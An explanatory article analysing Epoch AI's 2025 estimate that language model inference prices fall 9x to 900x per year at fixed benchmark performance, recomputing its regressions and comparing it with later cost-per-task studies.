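# Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how fast language model prices fall at fixed performance

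## What did Epoch AI measure, and what did it find?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become far cheaper to use since companies first sold access to them. In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, by Ben Cottier, Ben Snodin, David Owen and Tom Adamczewski. They chose several score levels on each of six standard tests of model performance and tracked the lowest price of a model that reached each level. They estimated that this price fell 9x to 900x per year, depending on the level, with a median of 50x.

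A rate of 9x per year means the price falls to one-ninth of its previous level each year, a drop of 89 percent. At the median rate of 50x, something that costs a dollar today would cost two cents a year from now.

Epoch's first example is the price of matching GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 33 percent, and the price of reaching that score fell by 40x per year. Epoch's table lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens at its release. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53 percent on the same questions. Epoch cautioned that the fastest drops in its headline range had all come in the most recent year, so it was less clear that they would persist.

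### Tokens, prices and fixed scores

A developer trains a model once, but running it to produce output, which is called inference, uses computing power every time. Companies that build software on top of a model usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their program send text to the model and receive text back. The provider counts this text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words, and posts one price per million input tokens and another, usually higher, per million output tokens.

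Each family of models splits text into tokens differently, and prices generally refer to the model's own tokens, as the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis explains in its *Benchmarking Methodology*. A million tokens therefore hold somewhat more text for one model than for another, which makes comparisons of Epoch's prices per million tokens slightly imprecise.

Comparing prices over time requires holding something constant. Holding the model constant shows little change in price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked list prices month by month and found that they changed in only 4.8 percent of cases for closed models, whose developers don't release the trained weights. Customers save money mainly by switching to a newer model that does the same work for less.

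Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the difference for January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell by about 7 percent a year, the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, and the price at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year. That last decline is much slower than any Epoch found, but Zhu covered a later period and included models across the whole range of prices, while Epoch followed only the cheapest ones.

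The price of a fixed score also doesn't track the price of the best model available, which can rise or fall. OpenAI cut its per-token prices by nearly 90 percent between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Yet OpenAI's leading model at the end of that period, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch three years earlier. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for the number of tokens models use as well as the price of each token, and estimated that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks was rising by 3x to 18x per year. Epoch's rates therefore apply to customers whose needs stay the same, while those who always want the strongest model may save nothing.

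### The six benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same scale. Epoch used six:

- MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from law to astronomy.
- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level.
- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from a collection of competition mathematics.
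- MATH level 5 covers the hardest tier of that collection. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's late-2023 model, scored 74 percent on MATH-500 and 36 percent here.
- HumanEval asks for short computer programs, and automatic tests check whether they work.
- Chatbot Arena shows people two chatbots' answers side by side and asks which is better. The votes produce an Elo rating, as in chess.

Five of the six benchmarks reward correct answers to short, self-contained problems. The sixth, Chatbot Arena, has no answer key, and its ratings reflect what people prefer in a conversation, including style. None of the six involves a long piece of work such as maintaining a large program. On each benchmark, Epoch followed score levels reached by models that set a record there when they were released, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

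### Where the prices and scores came from

Most of the prices came from Artificial Analysis, which records what providers charge. Artificial Analysis did not publish figures for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 models, so Epoch took those from its own database of API prices. Epoch's database supplied 9 of the 36 unique price observations behind the published trends. By a count of Epoch's table, they include eight of the eleven prices dated before 2024, and the trends that start from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 depend heavily on them.

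The benchmark scores came from a wider mix of sources. Epoch started with the scores that Artificial Analysis reports. It used its own test results for MATH level 5, which Artificial Analysis does not cover, and for missing GPQA Diamond scores. It filled gaps on the other benchmarks with scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, or with scores that developers reported for their own models. Epoch used the original MMLU, although Artificial Analysis's methodology uses a later version, MMLU-Pro.

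Mixing sources could distort a trend if one source tended to give the same models higher scores. Epoch checked this on GPQA Diamond, where it and Artificial Analysis had both tested the same models in 33 cases. The two scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, but the differences ran in both directions, so the average signed difference was only 0.1 points. Mixing these sources therefore adds noise to individual scores but no evident bias, at least on this benchmark. No such check exists for the scores that developers reported themselves.

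Epoch assumed one score because it had no GPQA Diamond result for GPT-4-0314, OpenAI's first dated version of GPT-4, from March 2023. It used the 33 percent scored by GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version, since the two had performed similarly on many other benchmarks.

This matters because that score is the threshold for the 40x figure. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024 at $0.50 per million tokens, scored exactly 33 percent in Epoch's table. If the threshold had been one point higher, the trend would have excluded Haiku. The effect would probably have been limited, since Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash two months later at $0.13, with a score of 39 percent.

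### The blended price

Because providers charge separately for input and output, Epoch needed a way to turn two prices into one. It followed the method that Artificial Analysis used at the time, a weighted average that counts the input price three times and the output price once:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its launch. The average of these prices, with input weighted three to one over output, is $37.50 per million tokens, the figure in Epoch's table.

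A 3:1 mix suits a customer who sends long documents and gets back short summaries, but someone who sends brief instructions and wants long texts pays mostly for output. The table below applies three mixes to GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Prices Tumble* lists GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30, and Artificial Analysis lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 and $15. The figures in the last two columns are calculated from the list prices and do not appear in Epoch's study.

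| Model | Input price | Output price | Blended 3:1 (Epoch) | Blended 1:1 | Blended 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 | $45.00 | $52.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | $15.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $12.00 |

The mix of input and output tokens affects the size of the fall as well as the price level. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the input price fell tenfold but the output price only fourfold. The combined price therefore fell by a factor of about 6.3 with Epoch's blend, 5 with an even mix, and about 4.4 with the output-heavy mix. These differences are small compared with the overall range of 9x to 900x.

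Artificial Analysis has since changed its formula to seven parts cached input (text the provider has already processed and stored for reuse, usually at a discount), two parts fresh input and one part output. Anyone extending Epoch's series with data from the Artificial Analysis website therefore has to recalculate the 3:1 average from the separate input and output prices.

Epoch used the developer's own price when the developer sold access to the model directly, as OpenAI does. Meta had no such service for its Llama models, which anyone can download and host, so Epoch used the median price across the companies that offered them.

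Epoch's use of the median matters because hosting companies charge very different amounts for the same model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) reports that these prices often span a 10x range. Epoch's "lowest price" is the median price of the cheapest qualifying model, so buyers could often have paid less for an open model.

When a provider charged more for versions of a model that accept longer texts, Epoch used only the price of the version with the shortest maximum length. When a provider changed the price of an existing model, Epoch entered the model again with the new price and the date of the change. GPT-3, for example, appears at $60 in November 2021 and at $20 in September 2022. Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because they use so many more tokens that comparing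 prices per token would be misleading.

These are all list prices. Large customers negotiate discounts, and providers offer cheaper rates for work that can wait. As Zhu points out about similar data, if such discounts grew over time, the prices customers paid fell faster than list prices, but public records don't show whether the discounts grew.

### The estimate before Epoch's, and Epoch's own later summary

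Before Epoch's study, *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) estimated that the cost of a model of equivalent performance was falling by 10x every year. Guido Appenzeller wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and so has a stake in optimism about the market, but the method was simple and open enough to check. For each month, Appenzeller found the cheapest model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta that scored at least 42 on MMLU, averaging input and output prices equally. The price fell from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in November 2021 to $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B three years later, a thousandfold drop. At a higher MMLU score of 83, the price had fallen by a factor of about 62 since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or roughly 12x per year.

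Epoch's data support the first of these results. Its series for GPT-3's score on MMLU also starts at $60 and falls to $0.07 by October 2024. The series includes Llama 3.2 3B at $0.08, slightly above Appenzeller's figure, which was the price at a single hosting company. The two studies differ because Epoch looked at more benchmarks and higher scores, where most of the trends it found were steeper than 10x.

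Epoch's year-end review, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, later described the result more loosely. It reported a ">10x and larger drop" in the price per token at equivalent performance between April 2023 and March 2025, and said that any AI capability in existence would soon be very cheap if the trends held up. The review gave no yearly rate. A tenfold drop over those two years is only about 3x per year, slower than the slowest trend in the study, so the review's figure is only a loose lower bound.

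## How is a yearly rate calculated from a list of prices?

Epoch AI calculated each yearly rate by fitting a line to the lowest prices for one score level over time. The slope of that line gives the rate.

### Choosing the score levels and the models

Epoch added a new score threshold each time a model beat every earlier model on a benchmark. On MMLU, the first threshold was GPT-3's score of 43.9 percent. Later thresholds came from GPT-3.5 (64.8 percent), GPT-3.5 Turbo (68 percent), GPT-4 (86 percent) and GPT-4 Turbo (87 percent).

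Each threshold is named after the model that set it, but the name refers to a score on one benchmark, not to general ability. On HumanEval, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo sets a higher threshold than GPT-4 despite being cheaper, because its June 2023 version scored 71 percent and GPT-4 scored 67 percent.

For each threshold, Epoch went through the models in order of release date and kept only those that scored at or above the threshold at a lower blended price than every earlier model that had. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, this rule left six models. At least 30 other entries in Epoch's data also met this threshold but didn't set a new low price. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, cost $6 per million tokens in March 2024, the same as Mistral Large a week earlier. Llama 3 70B cost $0.89 in April, but Claude 3 Haiku had been available at $0.50 since March.

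Each series tracks the price of getting at least a certain score, with no upper limit. For example, the series for GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9 percent ends with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scored 75 percent.

In *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also followed record-low prices, but they sorted models into bands with an upper limit, such as 30 to 50 percent on MMLU-Pro. A cheap model with a high score then counts only in its own band. Epoch's rule is closer to a buyer's actual choice, since someone who needs 40 percent can use a model that scores 75 percent if it costs less.

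Gundlach and colleagues also explained why they kept only the cheapest models. Developers build many models mainly for prestige, research or training other models, rather than for low running costs. When they included every model at a given quality level, prices fell much more slowly, and they were not sure why. In *The Price of Progress*, they again found slower declines, by almost a factor of two, when they included all models. Epoch's rates likewise describe the lowest price at a given performance level, which can fall much faster than the typical price.

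The rule also guarantees that every series falls. A series does not rise when a provider withdraws the cheapest model, and it gets no new entry until a cheaper model appears. Even prices that varied at random within a fixed range would produce a falling series. A downward slope is therefore not evidence of progress by itself, and only its steepness is informative.

### Fitting the line

Epoch fitted a line only to price series with at least four entries, which excluded some performance thresholds. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set an MMLU record of 88 percent in June 2024, but a price series at that level could have included at most three entries from Epoch's data.

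The line is a log-linear regression, which means a straight line through the logarithms of the prices:

ln P = a + bt

Here P is the blended price, t is the time in years, a sets the starting level and b is the slope. When t increases by one year, ln P changes by b, so the price is multiplied by e^b. Because prices fall, b is negative, and the number by which the price is divided each year is:

yearly factor = e^(−b)

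A slope of −2.3 corresponds to 10x per year, and a slope of −4.6 to 100x. The regression picks the values of a and b that make the squared gaps between the line and the actual logarithms as small as possible in total. The slope that does this is:

b = Σ(t − mean t)(ln P − mean ln P) ÷ Σ(t − mean t)²

A linear regression on the prices themselves works badly when they fall from tens of dollars to a few cents, because it assumes that they fall by the same number of dollars each year. For GPT-4's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, the fitted price falls by about $23 a year and drops below zero in July 2024.

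Epoch's stated reason for choosing the log-linear model was that it had a much lower Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score for comparing statistical models. Stata's *IC note*, from the manual of a statistics program, gives the formula:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, k is the number of estimated parameters, and N is the number of observations. A lower score is better. A closer fit lowers the score, and each extra parameter adds a penalty that raises it. The linear and log-linear models both have an intercept, a slope and an error variance, so they have the same penalty and their scores differ only because of fit.

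According to Stata, two likelihoods can be compared only if they measure the same thing, but here one model describes dollars and the other describes logarithms of dollars. LibreTexts' *Linear or Poisson Regression*, a chapter in an open online textbook, likewise calls comparisons invalid when the models transform the outcome differently.

Adding twice the sum of the ln P values to the log-linear model's BIC fixes this by converting it to the dollar scale. After the conversion, the log-linear model's BIC is still about 14 points lower for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap of more than 10 as very strong evidence, so the result supports Epoch's choice, at least for this series, though the criterion is only approximate with so few observations.

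### GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, step by step

The 40x figure comes from the six models in the table below. The prices and fitted values are Epoch's, and the times and logarithms were calculated from its data.

| Model | Date | Years since GPT-4 (t) | Price per million tokens (P) | ln P | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0.00 | $37.50 | 3.62 | $53.03 |
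| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 0.65 | $15.00 | 2.71 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 0.96 | $6.00 | 1.79 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | 0.97 | $0.50 | −0.69 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 1.16 | $0.13 | −2.04 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 1.75 | $0.12 | −2.12 | $0.08 |

The mean of t is 0.915 and the mean of ln P is 0.545. The numerator of the slope formula is then −6.28 and the denominator is 1.67, so b is about −3.75. The price therefore falls by a factor of e^3.75, or about 42, each year, which Epoch gives as 40x. At that rate, the price halves roughly every ten weeks.

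A simpler method would compare only the first and last prices. They differ by a factor of about 312 over 21 months, or about 27x per year. The regression gives a higher figure because it fits a line to all six prices, and that line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

The actual prices also fell much less evenly than the line. Between late February and early May 2024, the lowest price dropped from $6 to $0.13, a factor of 46. It fell by only one cent in the next seven months.

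That last cent has a large effect on the result. If Phi 4 had cost two cents more, Epoch's rule would have excluded it and the same calculation would have given about 75x per year, almost twice the actual estimate, even though buyers would have faced nearly the same lowest price. The series records a long period of stable prices only if a slightly cheaper model ends it.

With six points this scattered, the slope is very uncertain. A standard 90 percent confidence interval calculated from the same data runs from about 4x to about 400x per year. This interval is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that each price departs from the line independently of the others, which is not true of a series of record lows. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues used 53 price observations for their main estimate on GPQA Diamond, and the upper end of their 90 percent interval was less than five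 times the lower end.

### All 21 trends

The next table shows the yearly rate for every series in Epoch's published data, calculated in the same way. These rates are based on Epoch's rounded prices and dates, so they can differ slightly from Epoch's own figures, which use unrounded prices. The first date in each row is the release date of the model that set the threshold.

| Benchmark | Threshold model and score | First date | Last date | Points | Rate per year |
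|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3 (43.9%) | Nov 2021 | Oct 2024 | 9 | 12x |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 (64.8%) | Nov 2022 | Oct 2024 | 7 | 16x |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo (68%) | Mar 2023 | Oct 2024 | 6 | 9x |
| MMLU | GPT-4 (86%) | Mar 2023 | Feb 2025 | 5 | 16x |
| MMLU | GPT-4 Turbo (87%) | Nov 2023 | Feb 2025 | 5 | 36x |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 (33%) | Mar 2023 | Dec 2024 | 6 | 42x |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 Turbo (50%) | Nov 2023 | Dec 2024 | 6 | 47x |
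| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o (53%) | May 2024 | Dec 2024 | 4 | 880x |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56%) | Jun 2024 | Feb 2025 | 4 | 250x |
| MATH-500 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (44%) | Jun 2023 | Oct 2024 | 6 | 18x |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4 Turbo (74%) | Nov 2023 | Dec 2024 | 6 | 170x |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o (79%) | May 2024 | Dec 2024 | 4 | 700x |
| MATH level 5 | GPT-4 (23%) | Jun 2023 | Dec 2024 | 5 | 73x |
| MATH level 5 | GPT-4 Turbo (36%) | Nov 2023 | Dec 2024 | 6 | 160x |
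| MATH level 5 | GPT-4o (48%) | May 2024 | Dec 2024 | 4 | 700x |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 (67%) | Mar 2023 | Jul 2024 | 7 | 37x |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo (71%) | Jun 2023 | Dec 2024 | 6 | 9x |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | Mar 2023 | Oct 2024 | 7 | 10x |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 (1186) | Mar 2023 | Oct 2024 | 6 | 75x |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 Turbo (1256) | Nov 2023 | Sep 2024 | 5 | 245x |
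| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4o (1285) | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | 5 | 180x |

The median of these rates is 47x, which is consistent with Epoch's rounded figure of 50x. The rates range from 9x to 880x, in line with Epoch's range of 9x to 900x.

The median gives every trend the same weight, whatever its length. The trend for GPT-3's level on MMLU has nine prices over almost three years, while the one for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond has four prices over seven months. Six of the 21 trends cover less than a year, so their yearly rates are extrapolated on the assumption that prices would have kept falling at the same pace.

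The trends also overlap heavily. Their 119 entries come from only 36 unique price observations. GPT-4o's launch price of $7.50 appears in ten trends and Phi 4's price of $0.12 in nine, so a mistake in either price would change many of the rates.

The GPT-4o trends on MATH-500 and MATH level 5 consist of the same four models at the same prices, so the 700x in both rows is one result counted twice. Counting it once lowers the median slightly, to about 45x.

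The MMLU trends for GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differ by one entry, the GPT-3.5 price of $20 in November 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed about three months later at $2, and including the earlier price raises the rate from 9x to 16x. The 21 rates are therefore far from independent, and the median of 50x rests on much less evidence than 21 separate measurements would provide.

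## Why do the rates range from 9x to 900x?

Much of the spread depends on when each trend begins. Prices fell by 9x to 75x per year for scores that models first reached by mid-2023, and by 180x or more per year for scores first reached in 2024. The choice of benchmark also matters, and the highest rates depend on one small model, Phi 4. Rates that Epoch AI did not publish are calculated from its rounded prices.

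### Benchmark, score level and starting date

The price of matching GPT-4 Turbo fell by 36x per year on MMLU and by 245x on Chatbot Arena, although both trends start with the same model at $15 in November 2023. The rates differ because a cheap model matched GPT-4 Turbo much sooner on Chatbot Arena than on MMLU. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.26, beat GPT-4 Turbo's Arena rating but missed the 87 percent threshold on MMLU. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives its MMLU score as 81.8 percent. The lowest price for a model that met the MMLU threshold was still $3.50 in July 2024, and it did not fall again until February 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash brought it to $0.18.

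Small models are cheap to run but tend to know fewer facts, a weakness that Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledged in their model Phi 4. MMLU tests broad knowledge, which probably helps explain why none of its five price trends is faster than 36x.

The choice of benchmark can't explain the whole range, because the rates on GPQA Diamond alone run from 42x to 880x. On most benchmarks, prices fell faster for higher scores. On MATH-500, the rate was 18x for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, 170x for GPT-4 Turbo's and 700x for GPT-4o's. HumanEval is an exception, with 37x for GPT-4's score and 9x for GPT-3.5 Turbo's slightly higher score. The trend for GPT-4's score starts at $37.50 and includes the drop to $3.25 three months later, when GPT-3.5 Turbo beat that score. The trend for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score starts after that drop.

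Models generally reached the higher scores later, so the level of a score is hard to separate from its date. Grouping the 21 trends by starting date gives a clear pattern:

| Start of trend | Number of trends | Slowest | Median | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2023 | 11 | 9x | 16x | 75x |
| November 2023 | 5 | 36x | 160x | 245x |
| May to June 2024 | 5 | 180x | 700x | 880x |

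Later trends are also shorter, which makes extreme yearly rates more likely. A price that halves in one month is falling at a rate of about 4,000x per year, but few prices keep halving every month for a year.

The score level itself seems to affect the rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues compared bands of GPQA Diamond scores over the same period, April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of running the benchmark fell by 31x per year in the highest band and by 1.7x per year in the lowest.

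### Did prices start falling faster in 2024?

To test the effect of the period, Epoch AI removed every price from before January 2024 from the lowest-price series it had already selected and fitted the lines again. The median rate rose from 50x to 200x per year. Rates also rose overall for scores that models had first reached before 2024, so the increase did not come only from newer, higher thresholds. Epoch concluded that prices had recently begun falling faster across performance levels and benchmarks.

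Repeating the test with the published table gives a median of 195x, which agrees with Epoch's result, but the acceleration is uneven. Of the fourteen trends that began before 2024 and still have at least four prices after the cut, ten speed up and four slow down. At GPT-4 Turbo's level, all five rates rise at least fourfold, and the GPQA Diamond rate rises from 47x to about 920x. The rate for GPT-3's score on MMLU drops from 12x to between 3x and 4x, and the rate for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond from 42x to about 25x.

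The median of these 14 older trends hardly changes, from about 37x before the cut to 32x after it. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore strong for scores around GPT-4 Turbo's level but weak for lower ones. One likely reason is that the cheapest models at the lower levels were already very small. Llama 3.2 3B, which matched GPT-3 on MMLU in September 2024, has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so developers had less to gain from shrinking models further.

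Cutting the data also leaves some very short series. For GPT-4 Turbo's rating on Chatbot Arena, the four remaining prices span just over four months. The price fell 58-fold in that time, and extending the trend to a full year gives a rate of more than 30,000x.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) provides separate evidence for a change in 2024, based on 62 hand-collected prices of well-known models. Du used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after a given date fit the data much better than a single line. Splitting the data at May 2024 gave the best fit (F = 5.74, p = 0.005).

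That p-value overstates the evidence, because Du tried many dates and picked the one with the strongest result, while the standard test assumes a date chosen in advance. Du also did not hold quality fixed, so a change in the mix of models on sale could produce a break by itself. The date fits Epoch's finding, but it doesn't show whether the fastest declines will persist, which Epoch left open.

### The four prices behind the 900x figure

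The top of Epoch's range is the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53 percent on GPQA Diamond. Four models make up the trend:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | $7.50 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | $6.00 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | $2.19 | 61% |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell by a factor of about 62 in seven months, and the 900x figure is that pace extrapolated to a full year. Most of the fall came in the last step, an 18-fold drop in less than three months.

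Phi 4 scored 53 percent, exactly the minimum required. If it had scored one point lower, the trend would have continued with DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 in late December and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18 in February 2025, and the rate would have been about 150x per year.

Nine of the trends end with Phi 4, including the three fastest. Without that model, the two 700x trends on mathematics benchmarks would have only three prices each, too few for Epoch to include them. The fastest rate would drop from 900x to about 290x, while the median would fall only from 47x to about 37x.

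Whether Phi 4 belongs in the trend depends on what "GPT-4o's level" means. In the developers' own tests, Phi 4 scored clearly higher than GPT-4o on science questions and competition mathematics but far lower on some other tasks. The table below gives the scores from Abdin and colleagues. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required format.

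| Test | Phi 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi 4's developers argued that the SimpleQA score makes the model look worse than it is, because they trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer instead of guessing. They accepted the IFEval result as a real weakness. A customer who needed answers to science questions could have replaced GPT-4o with Phi 4 and saved about 98 percent, but one who needed facts or strict formatting could not.

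### Noisy scores, overfitting and missing models

Epoch's standard error on GPQA Diamond is about 3 percentage points. If Phi 4's true accuracy is 53 percent, it would score below the threshold in about half of repeated tests. The average gap of 2.9 points between Epoch's scores and those of Artificial Analysis is about as large as we would expect from this error.

Random errors in scores can also make a series of record-low prices drop too early. A cheap model that passes the threshold by luck sets a new low, and more expensive models that pass later can't undo it. When several cheap models score close to the threshold, one of them is likely to pass by chance.

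The 700x trends have a similar weak point. In Epoch's data, GPT-4o mini exactly matched GPT-4o's score on both mathematics benchmarks, so the lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 to $0.26 in two months. Abdin and colleagues tested both models on a version of the MATH benchmark, and GPT-4o mini scored slightly lower, at 73.0 against 74.6.

Epoch also warned about overfitting, where a model scores better on a benchmark than its general ability justifies. Developers may train on the test questions by accident, or design the training with the test in mind. Epoch thought the second practice had become more common since 2024. If it helped cheap models more than expensive ones, part of the acceleration in 2024 would reflect better test scores without an equal gain in usefulness.

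The evidence suggests that Phi 4 did not simply memorise test answers. Its developers removed known test questions from the training data, then tested the model on the American AMC mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had finished collecting that data. Phi 4 outscored much larger models there too. However, its training concentrated on question answering and reasoning, and much of the data was text generated by other models for that purpose. Phi 4's scores on science and mathematics can therefore be genuine and still be weak evidence of its other abilities.

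Epoch may also have missed some cheaper models. It replied that such gaps were unlikely to change the trends much, because the cheapest models at a given level tend to be well known. This is reasonable, but even a well-known model can have the wrong date in the data. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, but Epoch's table lists it at $12 with a date of August 2024. Correcting the date and keeping the price would lower the rate for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond from 42x to about 35x.

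Some prices may instead appear too early. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 forum analysis that Artificial Analysis lists current prices instead of launch prices. Epoch entered known price changes separately, but its table gives the May and September 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash the same price, $0.13, and both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro the same price, $2.19. This suggests that Epoch may have attached some later prices to earlier release dates.

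### What made prices fall?

Epoch named two well-known causes, smaller models and more cost-effective hardware, and said that other important causes might be hard to determine from public information. It did not estimate how much any of them contributed. It thought lower profit margins might explain some of the drops but found no clear evidence for this. In its review at the end of 2025, Epoch described the price cuts as a sign of both more competition and large efficiency gains.

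Smaller models are cheaper because the computation per token grows with the number of parameters in use. Phi 4, for example, has 14 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models can be large and still save computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, which Du describes as an 18-fold saving in computation per token.

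Competition could lower prices even if costs stayed the same. To separate this effect from falling costs, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with open licences. Any company with suitable hardware can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. If prices across the whole market fall much faster than open-model prices, the difference may come from shrinking profit margins.

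Across all models, prices fell much faster in the highest band of MMLU-Pro scores than in the lowest. Among open models, the declines were slower and more uniform, at 7x to 28x per year, with a geometric mean of 11.8x. The authors concluded that much of the fastest decline, at 100x to 1,000x per year, was probably due to competition and other non-technical factors.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because Gundlach and colleagues used current prices to exclude improvements in hardware. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most closed models keep their launch price, while hosting companies often cut the prices of open models. An old open model therefore appears in the data below its launch price, which makes the decline from old to new open models look smaller. This affects closed models much less, so using current prices probably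 exaggerates the contrast between open and closed models.

There is better evidence that closed models had room for price cuts. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Phi 4 is an open model, and the three before it in the 900x trend are closed. Part of the 18-fold drop at the end of that trend may therefore reflect the usual price gap between closed and open models, as well as progress during those three months.

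In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues also found a sudden price drop among models scoring 40 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, the range that includes GPT-4o's score. Open models showed no such drop, which again suggests that competition caused it. Over the whole period they studied, however, they estimated that better algorithms lowered prices by about 3x per year, more than competition did.

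OpenAI's finances give little support to the idea that margins collapsed. Fortune (2025) describes the company's compute margin as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that this margin rose from roughly 35 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent at the end of that year and 70 percent in October 2025.

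A company with a 35 percent margin can cut its prices only by a factor of about 1.5 before it sells at cost. OpenAI's figure covers all its paid products, including ChatGPT subscriptions, so the margin on a particular model sold by the token could have been much higher. Muppidi reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's gross margin, a broader measure, moved the other way, falling from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 as server costs grew faster than revenue.

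How long the fastest declines can last depends on their cause. Price cuts from competition stop once prices approach the cost of running the models, while technical improvements can keep lowering that cost. Gundlach and colleagues noted in their forum analysis that the decline across all models seemed to be slowing by mid-2025 and had come much closer to the rate for open models.

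## Do studies of the cost per task find the same rate?

Most later studies find slower declines. Two studies that counted the full cost of benchmark tasks, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use, found that the cost of a given score fell by roughly 5x to 13x per year, compared with Epoch AI's median of 50x per year for the price of tokens. The studies also differ in the periods they cover, the models they include and what they hold fixed, so token use explains only part of the gap.

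### Why a cheaper token can produce a more expensive answer

The cost of an answer is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose one model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a physics question in 500 tokens. A second model costs $2 per million but uses 10,000 tokens, most of them for intermediate reasoning. Ignoring the cost of the input, the first answer costs half a cent and the second costs two cents, which is four times as much even though the second model costs one fifth as much per token.

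Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 estimate because of this problem. Cottier (2025), the study's lead author, explained in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that these models also score higher on many tasks when users spend more on running them. One reasoning model can therefore reach several scores, each at a different cost.

### Epoch's check on evaluation cost

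Other models also vary in how many tokens they use. Epoch recorded token use in its own benchmark runs, so it could estimate six trends in evaluation cost, the total cost of running a model on a benchmark. It found that evaluation costs had fallen at similar rates to prices per token. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, where evaluation cost fell 200x per year and the price per token fell 400x.

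A price that falls 400x per year halves every 42 days, and one that falls 200x per year halves every 48 days, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If both trends follow the same models, the twofold difference means that token use per run roughly doubled each year.

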